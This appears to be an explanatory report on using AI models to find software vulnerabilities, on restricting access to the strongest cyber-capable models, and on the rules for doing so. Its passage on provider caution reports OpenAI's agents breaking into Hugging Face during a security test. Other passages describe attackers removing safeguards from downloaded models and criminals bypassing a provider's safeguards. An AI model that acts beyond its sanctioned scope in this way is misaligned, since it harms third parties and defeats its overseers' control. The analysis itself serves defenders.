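A harness can also change the form in which a model receives the code. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) compared a model that read source code with one that read a tree of the code's grammar and one that read a chart of the order in which its steps can run. The source-code model raised more false alarms but often caught flaws that the other two missed. The paper's main illustration shows the half of the test set on which the models disagreed most, so it exaggerates their overall differences.

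Before paying for any of this, a company should run its existing finder at least twice. GLM-5.3 found 121 flaws in an average run and 160 across two runs, so the second run added about a third. Tal and colleagues saw similar variation with Claude. Of its 161 reports that matched nothing in their scanner's results, 80 appeared in only one of five runs, though some may have been false alarms.

### Fuzzing and static analysis

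A fuzzer tests a program by running it, not by judging whether the code looks safe. It runs the program on an input, changes the input slightly and runs it again, thousands of times a second. If a change makes the program execute code it hadn't reached before, the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Whenever the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it.

Fuzzing works well for memory errors and for inputs that make a program hang. It's nearly useless for finding a missing permission check, because a web shop that shows a customer somebody else's order doesn't crash. Fuzzing also works poorly on files in strict formats, since most random changes make the program reject the file at once. AI models can fill some of these gaps. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* notes that Google's Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite that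 existing fuzzing had missed.

Finding more bugs with the same fuzzer soon becomes very expensive. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found in 2020 that each additional bug found in a day may require doubling the number of machines. At that rate, ten more bugs would take about a thousand times as many machines.

Combining different fuzzers works better than running one alone. In 2019 Yuanliang Chen and colleagues tested EnFuzz, which runs several fuzzers side by side and passes the useful inputs from each one to the others. With the same computing resources, EnFuzz found more bugs than any single fuzzer. It also found 60 new vulnerabilities in programs that others had already fuzzed heavily. Part of the benefit came from sharing inputs, because one fuzzer could get past an obstacle and another could explore the code behind it. Two AI finders that never exchange their results don't get that part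 of the benefit.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, using rules that people wrote in advance. A typical rule follows data from where users can enter it to where it could do harm, such as a database command. The tool reports the same flaws every time, and it lists all fifty copies of a repeated mistake where a model may list three. Tal and colleagues recommend using both static analysis and models. Their employer sells a static analysis tool, but they also report one case in which the models exposed a likely gap in it. Static analysis can't find mistakes that no rule describes, including most errors in an application's own logic.

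Both kinds of tool are cheap to run, and neither learned from the models' training data. They lose some of this independence when a company connects them to its AI finder. In DeepSec, for example, the models read only the files that pattern matching selects. The pattern matching would add safety if it ran separately and the models read everything, but that would cost more. If a model selects which functions to fuzz, the fuzzer will skip those the model classified as harmless.

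### Formal verification

A formal proof covers every possible input, while a fuzzer tries only some of them. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must never do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the steps before it.

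Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Researchers automatically converted existing fuzzing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz, so they didn't have to write a specification for each library by hand. Claude then proved that the compiled test programs would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

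Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. It is impossible to prove that a program can't crash while a crashing flaw remains, so attempting the proof exposes the flaw. Claude can fail to complete a proof, but the checker will reject any proof that overlooks a dangerous case. If 30 of the 66 remaining flaws in the example were crashes that the specification covers, a finished proof would mean that all 30 were gone, including any in Claude's blind spot.

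The weak point is the specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to 239 starting points in the libraries and to a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. The proofs don't cover functions that no fuzzing test called, so they share one of fuzzing's gaps. The test programs also do one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover flaws that depend on two processes using the same memory at the wrong moment. An encryption library could also meet a no-crash specification and still accept forged certificates.

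Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), an independent programmer, agrees in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. If the same model writes the program and the specification, it may leave the same case out of both, and the proof checker will accept the result.

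Even an unfinished proof can help find flaws. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to restate one of the company's programs in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The model was an ordinary one, but writing down exactly what each part of the program assumes is a different way to look for flaws.

### Memory-safe languages

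Developers can also remove a type of flaw without finding any examples of it. In C, a program can write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Languages such as Java, Rust and TypeScript normally check each access first. If somebody rewrote the earlier picture program in Rust and made the same multiplication mistake, a malicious file would make the program stop with an error instead of letting an attacker take it over.

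Memory-safe languages prevent memory errors without anyone having to find them, including errors that every finder would miss. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its developers began writing most new code in these languages. Because flaws are most common in new code, the developers could leave most of the old code alone, which kept the cost down.

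Other flaws remain. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 security flaws in a program written in TypeScript. The biggest groups were ways to bypass the program's own rules (68) and ways to make the server send requests to places it shouldn't (55). Rewriting old code also introduces new mistakes, and some may be of the kinds that AI finders overlook.

### Human researchers

There is little good data on flaws that people find and AI models miss, and the one direct comparison here shows the reverse. The security firm Forescout used AI models to find four new flaws in OpenNDS, software for public Wi-Fi login pages, including one that its own analysts had missed in an earlier manual review. A single flaw is weak evidence of either side's miss rate.

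People can draw on knowledge that isn't in the source code. An engineer who has worked on hospital pumps knows which settings nurses really use and which supposedly impossible combination of events happens every week. People can also recognize that a specification is wrong, which no tool that checks code against the specification can do. But they are expensive and slow, and people with the same education make similar mistakes, as the students did in their anti-missile programs.

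Human reviewers are also easily influenced. Ghanem points out that a person who reads a model's report before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Many researchers also now use AI to search for vulnerabilities, as Sunkavally did in ActiveMQ. To make the human search differ from the model's, a company should ask its specialists to examine the code before they see the model's report, and perhaps without using the same model. It can save money by giving them the parts that the harness can't run or that depend on unusual hardware.

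### Training models to make different mistakes

Providers could also try to train models that differ from one another. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examine how well this can work when every model learns from the same data. They study classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, and ask how often several of them all get the same case wrong. Their examples include bank loan decisions, but a case could also be a function that a vulnerability finder labels dangerous or safe.

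Let q be the probability that one classifier gets a particular case wrong. If k classifiers each learn from separate data, the probability that all of them get it wrong is qᵏ. For q = 0.1 and k = 5, that's one in 100,000, but training all five takes five times as much data.

When the classifiers share one dataset, the result depends on the source of their errors. Some errors come from random choices during training, and training again with new random choices may avoid them. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the training method is stable, meaning that with the same random choices and fresh data it usually gives the same answer. Let ρ be the largest probability, for any case, that the answer changes. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

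P(all k are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and k = 5, the bound is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. It holds for at least 90% of datasets but may fail for the rest.

Other errors come from gaps in the data. If a rare type of flaw makes up one in 1,000 examples, a dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7%. When the dataset has no examples of the flaw, every classifier may miss it, no matter how many the provider trains. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can reduce such errors.

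They also draw on an earlier result showing that, when a perfect rule exists, two classifiers that each learn from half of the data can fail together less often than one classifier that learns from all of it does. But each half-data classifier may be less accurate by itself, so a provider that competes on benchmark scores has little reason to train its models this way.

The proofs don't cover language models, and the paper leaves classifiers that share pretrained parts to future work. But the point about gaps probably still applies, because two providers that train on the same public code will both lack whatever that code lacks. Private data, such as Microsoft's records of past exploits and repairs, are more likely than a new set of random choices to make a model's mistakes differ from those of other models.

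### How to measure joint misses

A company can test a possible second finder before it commits to one.

1. Collect flaws that neither finder helped to discover or create.
2. Run both finders on the code separately, with the budget and harness they would have in normal use.
3. Count a flaw as found only if a report gives its location and cause.
4. Count the flaws that both finders miss, and the share of the first finder's misses that the second one catches.
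5. Run the first finder again and count how many of its own misses it now catches.

Suppose the company tests finders A and B on 200 planted flaws and gets this result.

| | B finds | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A finds | 130 | 30 |
| A misses | 10 | 30 |

Of the 200 flaws, A misses 40 and B misses 60. If they failed independently, they would share about 12 misses (40 × 60 / 200), but they share 30. B therefore catches 10 of A's 40 misses, or 25%. If another run of A catches 6 of those 40, adding B catches only 4 more flaws than rerunning A. A third finder, C, misses 100 of the 200 flaws but catches 18 of A's 40 misses, so it is probably a better purchase than B.

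The result supports only a "probably" because, with just 40 misses to work on, B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. A better first finder makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer misses. If A missed only 5% of flaws, the company would have to plant 800 to get 40 misses. Ghanem recommends reporting his coincident-failure ratio for each type of flaw. Breaking down these results the same way would make them more useful, but it would divide the same few misses into even smaller groups.

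Planted flaws may also differ from real ones. Someone planting a flaw may choose a textbook example or leave code that looks slightly out of place, whereas real flaws have survived review by programmers who thought the code was right. A model that plants flaws will tend to choose types it can already recognize.

Published flaws are real, but the models may have seen them in training. Ghanem cites a study in which a model's score on a popular set of vulnerabilities fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled samples. If both models have memorised the same published flaws, both will find them, and the test will not reveal the kinds of flaws they both miss.

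A cleaner method is to scan a program with both models now, store the results, and compare them a year later with the flaws other people have found since. Neither model can have learned about those flaws in advance. However, the providers will have replaced both models by then. And if most people who find flaws that year use the same few models, the comparison will include few of the flaws those models miss.

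## Spreading access, funding and control

A company can buy a second vulnerability finder on its own, but it can't pay the maintainers of all the open-source software it depends on or decide who may use the strongest models. Providers and governments make most of those decisions, and they have some good reasons to restrict the most capable finders to a small group.

### The case for few hands

Attackers can exploit software flaws using the same skills that security teams use to find and fix them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's public models block most cybersecurity work while vetted defenders get more freedom. In June, Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a public model with Mythos-level abilities. A provider can check identities and watch for misuse much more easily with a few hundred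 approved users than with millions.

Restricting access also gives defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls this the "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI before it is widely available to attackers. By October, Anthropic and Glasswing's partners had used that time to find more than 33,000 flaws of critical or high severity, according to Claims Journal.

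Large companies can also protect small organizations cheaply. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicts that schools, hospitals and utilities may move to services that a few trusted companies run and defend. One expert team can then patch a system for thousands of customers who could never hire one themselves. If one company controls the model, it can cut off an attacker's access, and the public knows whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Once thousands of people have their own copies, nobody can cut off an attacker, and it becomes harder to know who is responsible.

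Providers can also misjudge their own models. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman concedes that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. His admission supports caution about releasing models, but tighter limits on customers wouldn't have prevented this break-in because the agents were OpenAI's own.

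### Who decides who goes first

In their April essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie accept that Anthropic is trying to act responsibly, but object that a private company with limited staff and expertise decides alone which infrastructure gets protected first. If the company misses something in a hospital's software, the harm falls on "people who never had a say".

Schneier and Lie also doubt that about fifty organisations have enough specialist knowledge. An attacker who knows pacemakers or power plants well could guide a model through unusual software that it handles badly by itself. They therefore want access for medical-device specialists, control-system engineers and academic researchers. A reader, Steve, commented on the essay that they hadn't considered the risk of professors sharing the model with their graduate students.

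Just Security reports that European governments have asked why a private American company makes decisions that so strongly affect their national security. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes Anthropic as "behaving like a regulator" because it sets the terms of access and disclosure where no public rules exist. Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* approves of Glasswing's design, but notes that Anthropic volunteered for it and nothing obliges the next laboratory to do the same.

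Most of these critics object to a company deciding alone, but they don't want everyone to have the model. Schneier and Lie want independent audits, mandatory reporting of overall performance figures and funded access for researchers. Anthropic has since met a small part of these demands by publishing how many of the serious findings it checked were real, but it still chose which figures to publish.

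Giving the decision to a government wouldn't necessarily make it fairer, as the June order showed. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* warns that Australia may face a long queue or an opaque licensing system in which the US can suddenly revoke access. Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview.

### Wider vetted access

A simple example shows when approving more defenders is worthwhile. Suppose 10,000 important programs need scanning, and attackers will have an equally good model in eight months even without a leak. With narrow access, defenders scan and patch 250 programs a month, or 2,000 before attackers catch up. With wider access, they patch 750 a month, or 6,000. More users also make an early leak to attackers more likely, but wider access still protects more programs unless the leak comes within about eighty days,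 the time the larger group needs to patch 2,000.

This assumes that patching keeps up with scanning. If maintainers can patch only 250 programs a month, adding finders protects no more software but still raises the risk of a leak. Many open-source projects seem close to that position. Anthropic said in October that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough, despite the flaws its partners had found. So the best candidates for wider access are organisations that can fix what they find, such as a medical-device maker with its own programmers.

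Vetting excludes some applicants. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible tests for preventing misuse, but a company that writes hospital software could fail the first two because of the country it is in. It could still use Anthropic's public models, which let anyone look for flaws in their own source code, although the safeguards may interrupt an attempt to confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

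OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support for organisations that run essential services. In an earlier action plan, OpenAI argued that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay concentrated, so trusted defenders should get it quickly. Many small hospitals and water utilities have nobody who could operate such a model, so the plan would reach them through outside security contractors.

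TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this moves some of the oversight risk to contractors. Contractors often control their clients' computers through remote-management tools, and misuse of such tools accounted for 26% of threats in a 2026 report by the security firm Guardz. An attacker who broke into one contractor might get both the model and a route into all its clients.

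Giving more vetted users access mostly reduces neglect. It does little to reduce shared blind spots if the new users all run the same model, and the provider's share of all discoveries may even rise. Specialists help more than other users because they can supply knowledge the model lacks. Every user still depends on a provider that can withdraw the service.

### Open-weight models

A provider cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that open Chinese models would make an attractive back-up for some applications. The downloaded version also stays fixed, so the user can test it once with planted flaws and rely on it to behave the same way next month. However, the user has to pay for the computers to run it, and open-weight models usually do worse on the hardest flaws.

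Attackers can also download the model and keep it permanently, remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce this danger by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still well above its predecessor's 33%.

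Filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still scored 48 points higher than the old one, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without filtering, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. This makes the new Kimi less dangerous than it might have been, but it still gives attackers a far better tool than Moonshot's previous model did.

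Someone could also try to restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, but they could use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. Filtering probably works less well for hacking, because manuals are easy to find and paste into a prompt, and much of the skill is ordinary programming, which no developer would remove from a coding model.

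The hacking score also doesn't measure the effect on defenders. A better test would compare how many flaws the filtered and unfiltered versions find in unfamiliar code, how well they patch those flaws, and how often they turn them into working attacks. If filtering lowered all three equally, it would have made the model worse without favouring defenders. If it reduced attacks much more than finding and patching, other developers should adopt the same filtering.

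### Public finders

Governments could run their own systems for finding vulnerabilities, and some have started to. In the United States, DARPA required the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to publish their systems as open source, so any agency or hospital can run them. They were cheap to run in the contest, at an average of about $152 per task. But they depend on commercial language models, which users still have to pay for. Gold Eagle, the newer American programme, mainly receives reports of flaws and gets them patched.

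Britain's NCSC has its own vulnerability researchers, and in 2025 it announced a Vulnerability Research Initiative to work with outside specialists. The initiative could bring in people who search in unusual ways. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that also decides which flaws Britain keeps for spying, so foreign companies may distrust it for the same reason they may distrust Gold Eagle.

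The European Commission paid for security audits of open-source programs after Heartbleed, and in 2019 it offered rewards for finding flaws in about fifteen programs that its staff used, including the media player VLC. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a vulnerability database, but when it wanted to use the strongest AI system for finding vulnerabilities, it had to ask Anthropic for access and wait.

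A government could avoid that only by training a comparable model. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* concludes that Australia has no credible way to do this because it lacks the concentration of computing power, talent and capital. The EU has more of all three, and Axios reports that in June it launched a plan to greatly expand its data centres and chip production. Even if the plan succeeds, a European model trained on the same public code might miss many of the same vulnerabilities.

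Public money would probably improve safety more if it paid for searches that the AI companies have little reason to do. A public laboratory could buy used hospital pumps and factory controllers, hire engineers who know them, and fuzz their software on the real hardware. This would cost more per flaw than another scan of Linux, but it would find flaws where the popular models are probably weak. That is the only way a public finder can do much about shared blind spots. Like any finder, the laboratory would accumulate a store of unpatched flaws that someone could steal.

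### Paying maintainers

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, pays for work on open-source software that many others depend on. By late 2024 it had put about €23 million into about 60 projects, an average of roughly €380,000. FFmpeg, whose volunteers later complained about Google's reports, received about €158,000. The agency has also run a programme that pays for code audits and rewards people for finding flaws and for fixing them.

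Such rewards give people with unusual methods a reason to look at a small project. The curl project lost that incentive when it ended its payments. Most of the money, though, speeds up patching and does not diversify finders. Faster patching leaves fewer unpatched flaws for thieves to steal, and it helps users even if every finder misses the same kinds of flaws.

By November, Anthropic had reported 4,458 open-source flaws that weren't known to be patched. Fixing them all would cost about €7 million if each took twenty hours to reproduce, patch, test and release, at €80 an hour. That is less than a third of what the German agency had spent by late 2024, and under 1% of OpenAI's $1 billion. Even with funding, the work would take time, because few people know each project well enough and a new maintainer may need months to learn the code. Paying existing maintainers to work more hours is faster,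 where they want to.

Private programmes have more money than public ones, but they tie it to their sponsors' business. OpenAI's commitment largely pays for the use of its own models. Lightwell, which serves Red Hat's business customers, has $5 billion behind it, according to Poireault. A public grant can go to a software project with no commercial sponsor, and the maintainers can choose their own vulnerability finder. However, the project then depends on a government's budget, which a parliament can cut as suddenly as a company can end a subscription.

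### Contracts and switching drills

APRA (2026), Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed eleven institutions and reported in an April letter that some relied heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI. Few had tested a plan for replacing it. The institutions' contracts rarely dealt properly with audits, model changes, notice of incidents or changes in how the provider handled data.

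MinterEllison's *APRA's AI letter* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends putting all of these into the contract, along with rights to end the contract and move to another provider. Notice of a model change is especially useful for vulnerability finding, because a new version may find more flaws overall but miss a type that the old one caught. A user who knows the date of the change can rerun its planted-flaw tests.

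Contracts protect less against sudden interruptions than against planned ones. Suppose a company needs 40 days to switch providers and has a 10% chance each year of losing its current one for at least that long. Three-quarters of that risk comes from the provider's business decisions, and a contract guaranteeing 60 days' notice would give the company time to switch. The rest comes from government orders or break-ins that stop the service without notice. The company can also practise switching until it needs only 10 days, which would shorten the interruption in those cases.

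| Precaution | Average days a year without a finder | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40 days |
| Contract with 60 days' notice | 1 | 40 days |
| Switching drills | 1 | 10 days |
| Both | 0.25 | 10 days |

The contract and the drills are equally good on average, but only the drills would have shortened an interruption like the one in June, because a contract cannot require a provider to break the law. Drills also work for volunteer projects that use a free service without a contract.

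In a realistic drill, the company would switch off its main vulnerability finder without warning the development team, then have the team prepare its next release with the replacement. The company would record how long the first scan took and how many planted flaws the replacement found. It might discover that its harness uses a feature that only one provider offers. The old finder can scan the same release afterwards, so the drill takes staff time and computing power but needn't make the software less safe. Every few drills, the company should exclude all American providers, since a single order could restrict them all.

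Drills by individual companies miss a problem that appears only when everyone switches providers at once. Suppose provider A does 80% of all scanning and provider B does 15%, and every customer of A names B as its fallback. If A stops, B has to do more than six times its normal work. Each company's drill would have succeeded, because it ran alone. Banks and regulators already hold exercises where many firms practise for the same crisis, such as the Bank of England's SIMEX series, and a similar exercise for AI vulnerability discovery could reveal such a shortage in advance.

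### What financial regulators require

Banks have depended on a few cloud-computing companies for years, so their regulators have had time to write rules for this. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Before it relies on a supplier for an important function, it must consider how hard that supplier would be to replace. It also needs a tested exit plan, and the contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service.

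DORA also lets EU supervisors directly oversee the most critical suppliers. They named 19 in November 2025. They can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

Britain's rules on critical third parties work similarly. The first four providers, the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under oversight on 13 July (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate quickly with regulators and customers in a major incident. The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*,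 2026).

In January, a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Financial firms rely heavily on outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

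Overseeing the cloud companies addresses part of this risk, because customers can rent Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If one cloud fails, a bank can reach the same model through another, but it would lose access through all three if Anthropic withdrew the model.

Australia has no equivalent list, and APRA instead holds each institution responsible for its own suppliers. In its letter, APRA asks institutions to trace their whole supply chain, including their suppliers' suppliers, and to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. In a speech after the June order, APRA added "sovereign access risk", the danger that a decision in another country ends the service. It told boards to ask who controls access to each model and what they would do without that model.

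| Financial rule | Use for vulnerability finding | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of suppliers, and of their suppliers | Shows that two scanning products use the same model | Whether two different models miss the same flaws |
| Tested exit plan | Shortens the gap after a withdrawal | Flaws that only the lost model could find |
| Transition period | Gives users time after a business decision | Orders that stop the service at once |
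| Notice of incidents | Warns users that someone has stolen records of flaws | Maintainers who have no contract with the provider |
| Direct oversight of critical suppliers | Allows regulators to inspect how a provider stores flaws | Hospitals and other users outside finance |

The register would be the easiest of these to copy and perhaps the most useful, since many buyers don't know which model their scanner uses. Incident notices would have to go to a wider group than they do in finance, including open-source maintainers.

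None of the rules deals with shared blind spots. Financial regulators treat resilience mainly as keeping a service running or restoring it quickly, but a finder can run without an outage and still miss the same flaw for every customer. A replacement for cloud storage only needs to hold the same data and work as fast, whereas a second finder is most valuable if it gives different answers from the first. Regulators would have to add something like a test that plants flaws and measures how often two finders miss the same ones, and no financial rule provides a model for that.

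### Where the remedies conflict

An AI provider that can cut off an attacker's access to a hosted model can also cut off a hospital's, even if it vets its users. Publishing the model's weights removes the provider's power to do either. Neither option guarantees defenders uninterrupted access while still letting someone cut off attackers.

Continuity contracts run into the same difficulty. If a provider promises 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model and then learns that criminals have bypassed its safeguards, the provider may have to choose between keeping the promise and stopping the criminals. An exception for emergencies solves this for the provider, but customers need the guarantee most in an emergency. A better promise would cover the previous version of the model. Anthropic's older models kept running in June, and an older model is less likely to give attackers abilities they don't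 already have.

If a regulator publishes a table showing that every leading model misses a certain type of flaw, developers learn what to check by other means, but attackers also learn where to look. Publishing only overall miss rates would give attackers little help, but it would also give buyers little help in choosing a second finder. Regulators could give the detailed results to software makers first and publish them after the most exposed programs have been checked with another method.

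APRA expects institutions with early access to share what they learn with others, which helps smaller firms that have no access. But an unpatched flaw is more likely to leak as more people learn about it. The firms could share most of the benefit by describing the model's weaknesses and the methods that worked, while disclosing the details of unpatched flaws only to the maintainer.

Oversight may increase concentration. A compliance cost of £5 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a provider with sales of £5 billion, but 10% for one with sales of £50 million. The smaller provider might leave the market, and customers might take official oversight of the larger one as a mark of quality, even though Britain's regulators say that designation isn't the same as authorisation.

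Widening access to a model adds the least risk of misuse when the model is already public. A hospital supplier can keep a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a fallback, and practise using it, without giving attackers anything they couldn't download themselves, though the fallback will miss some flaws that Mythos would find. Wider access to Mythos carries a significant risk of misuse, so providers have more reason to ask what each new user would do with it and whether that user could patch the flaws it finds.
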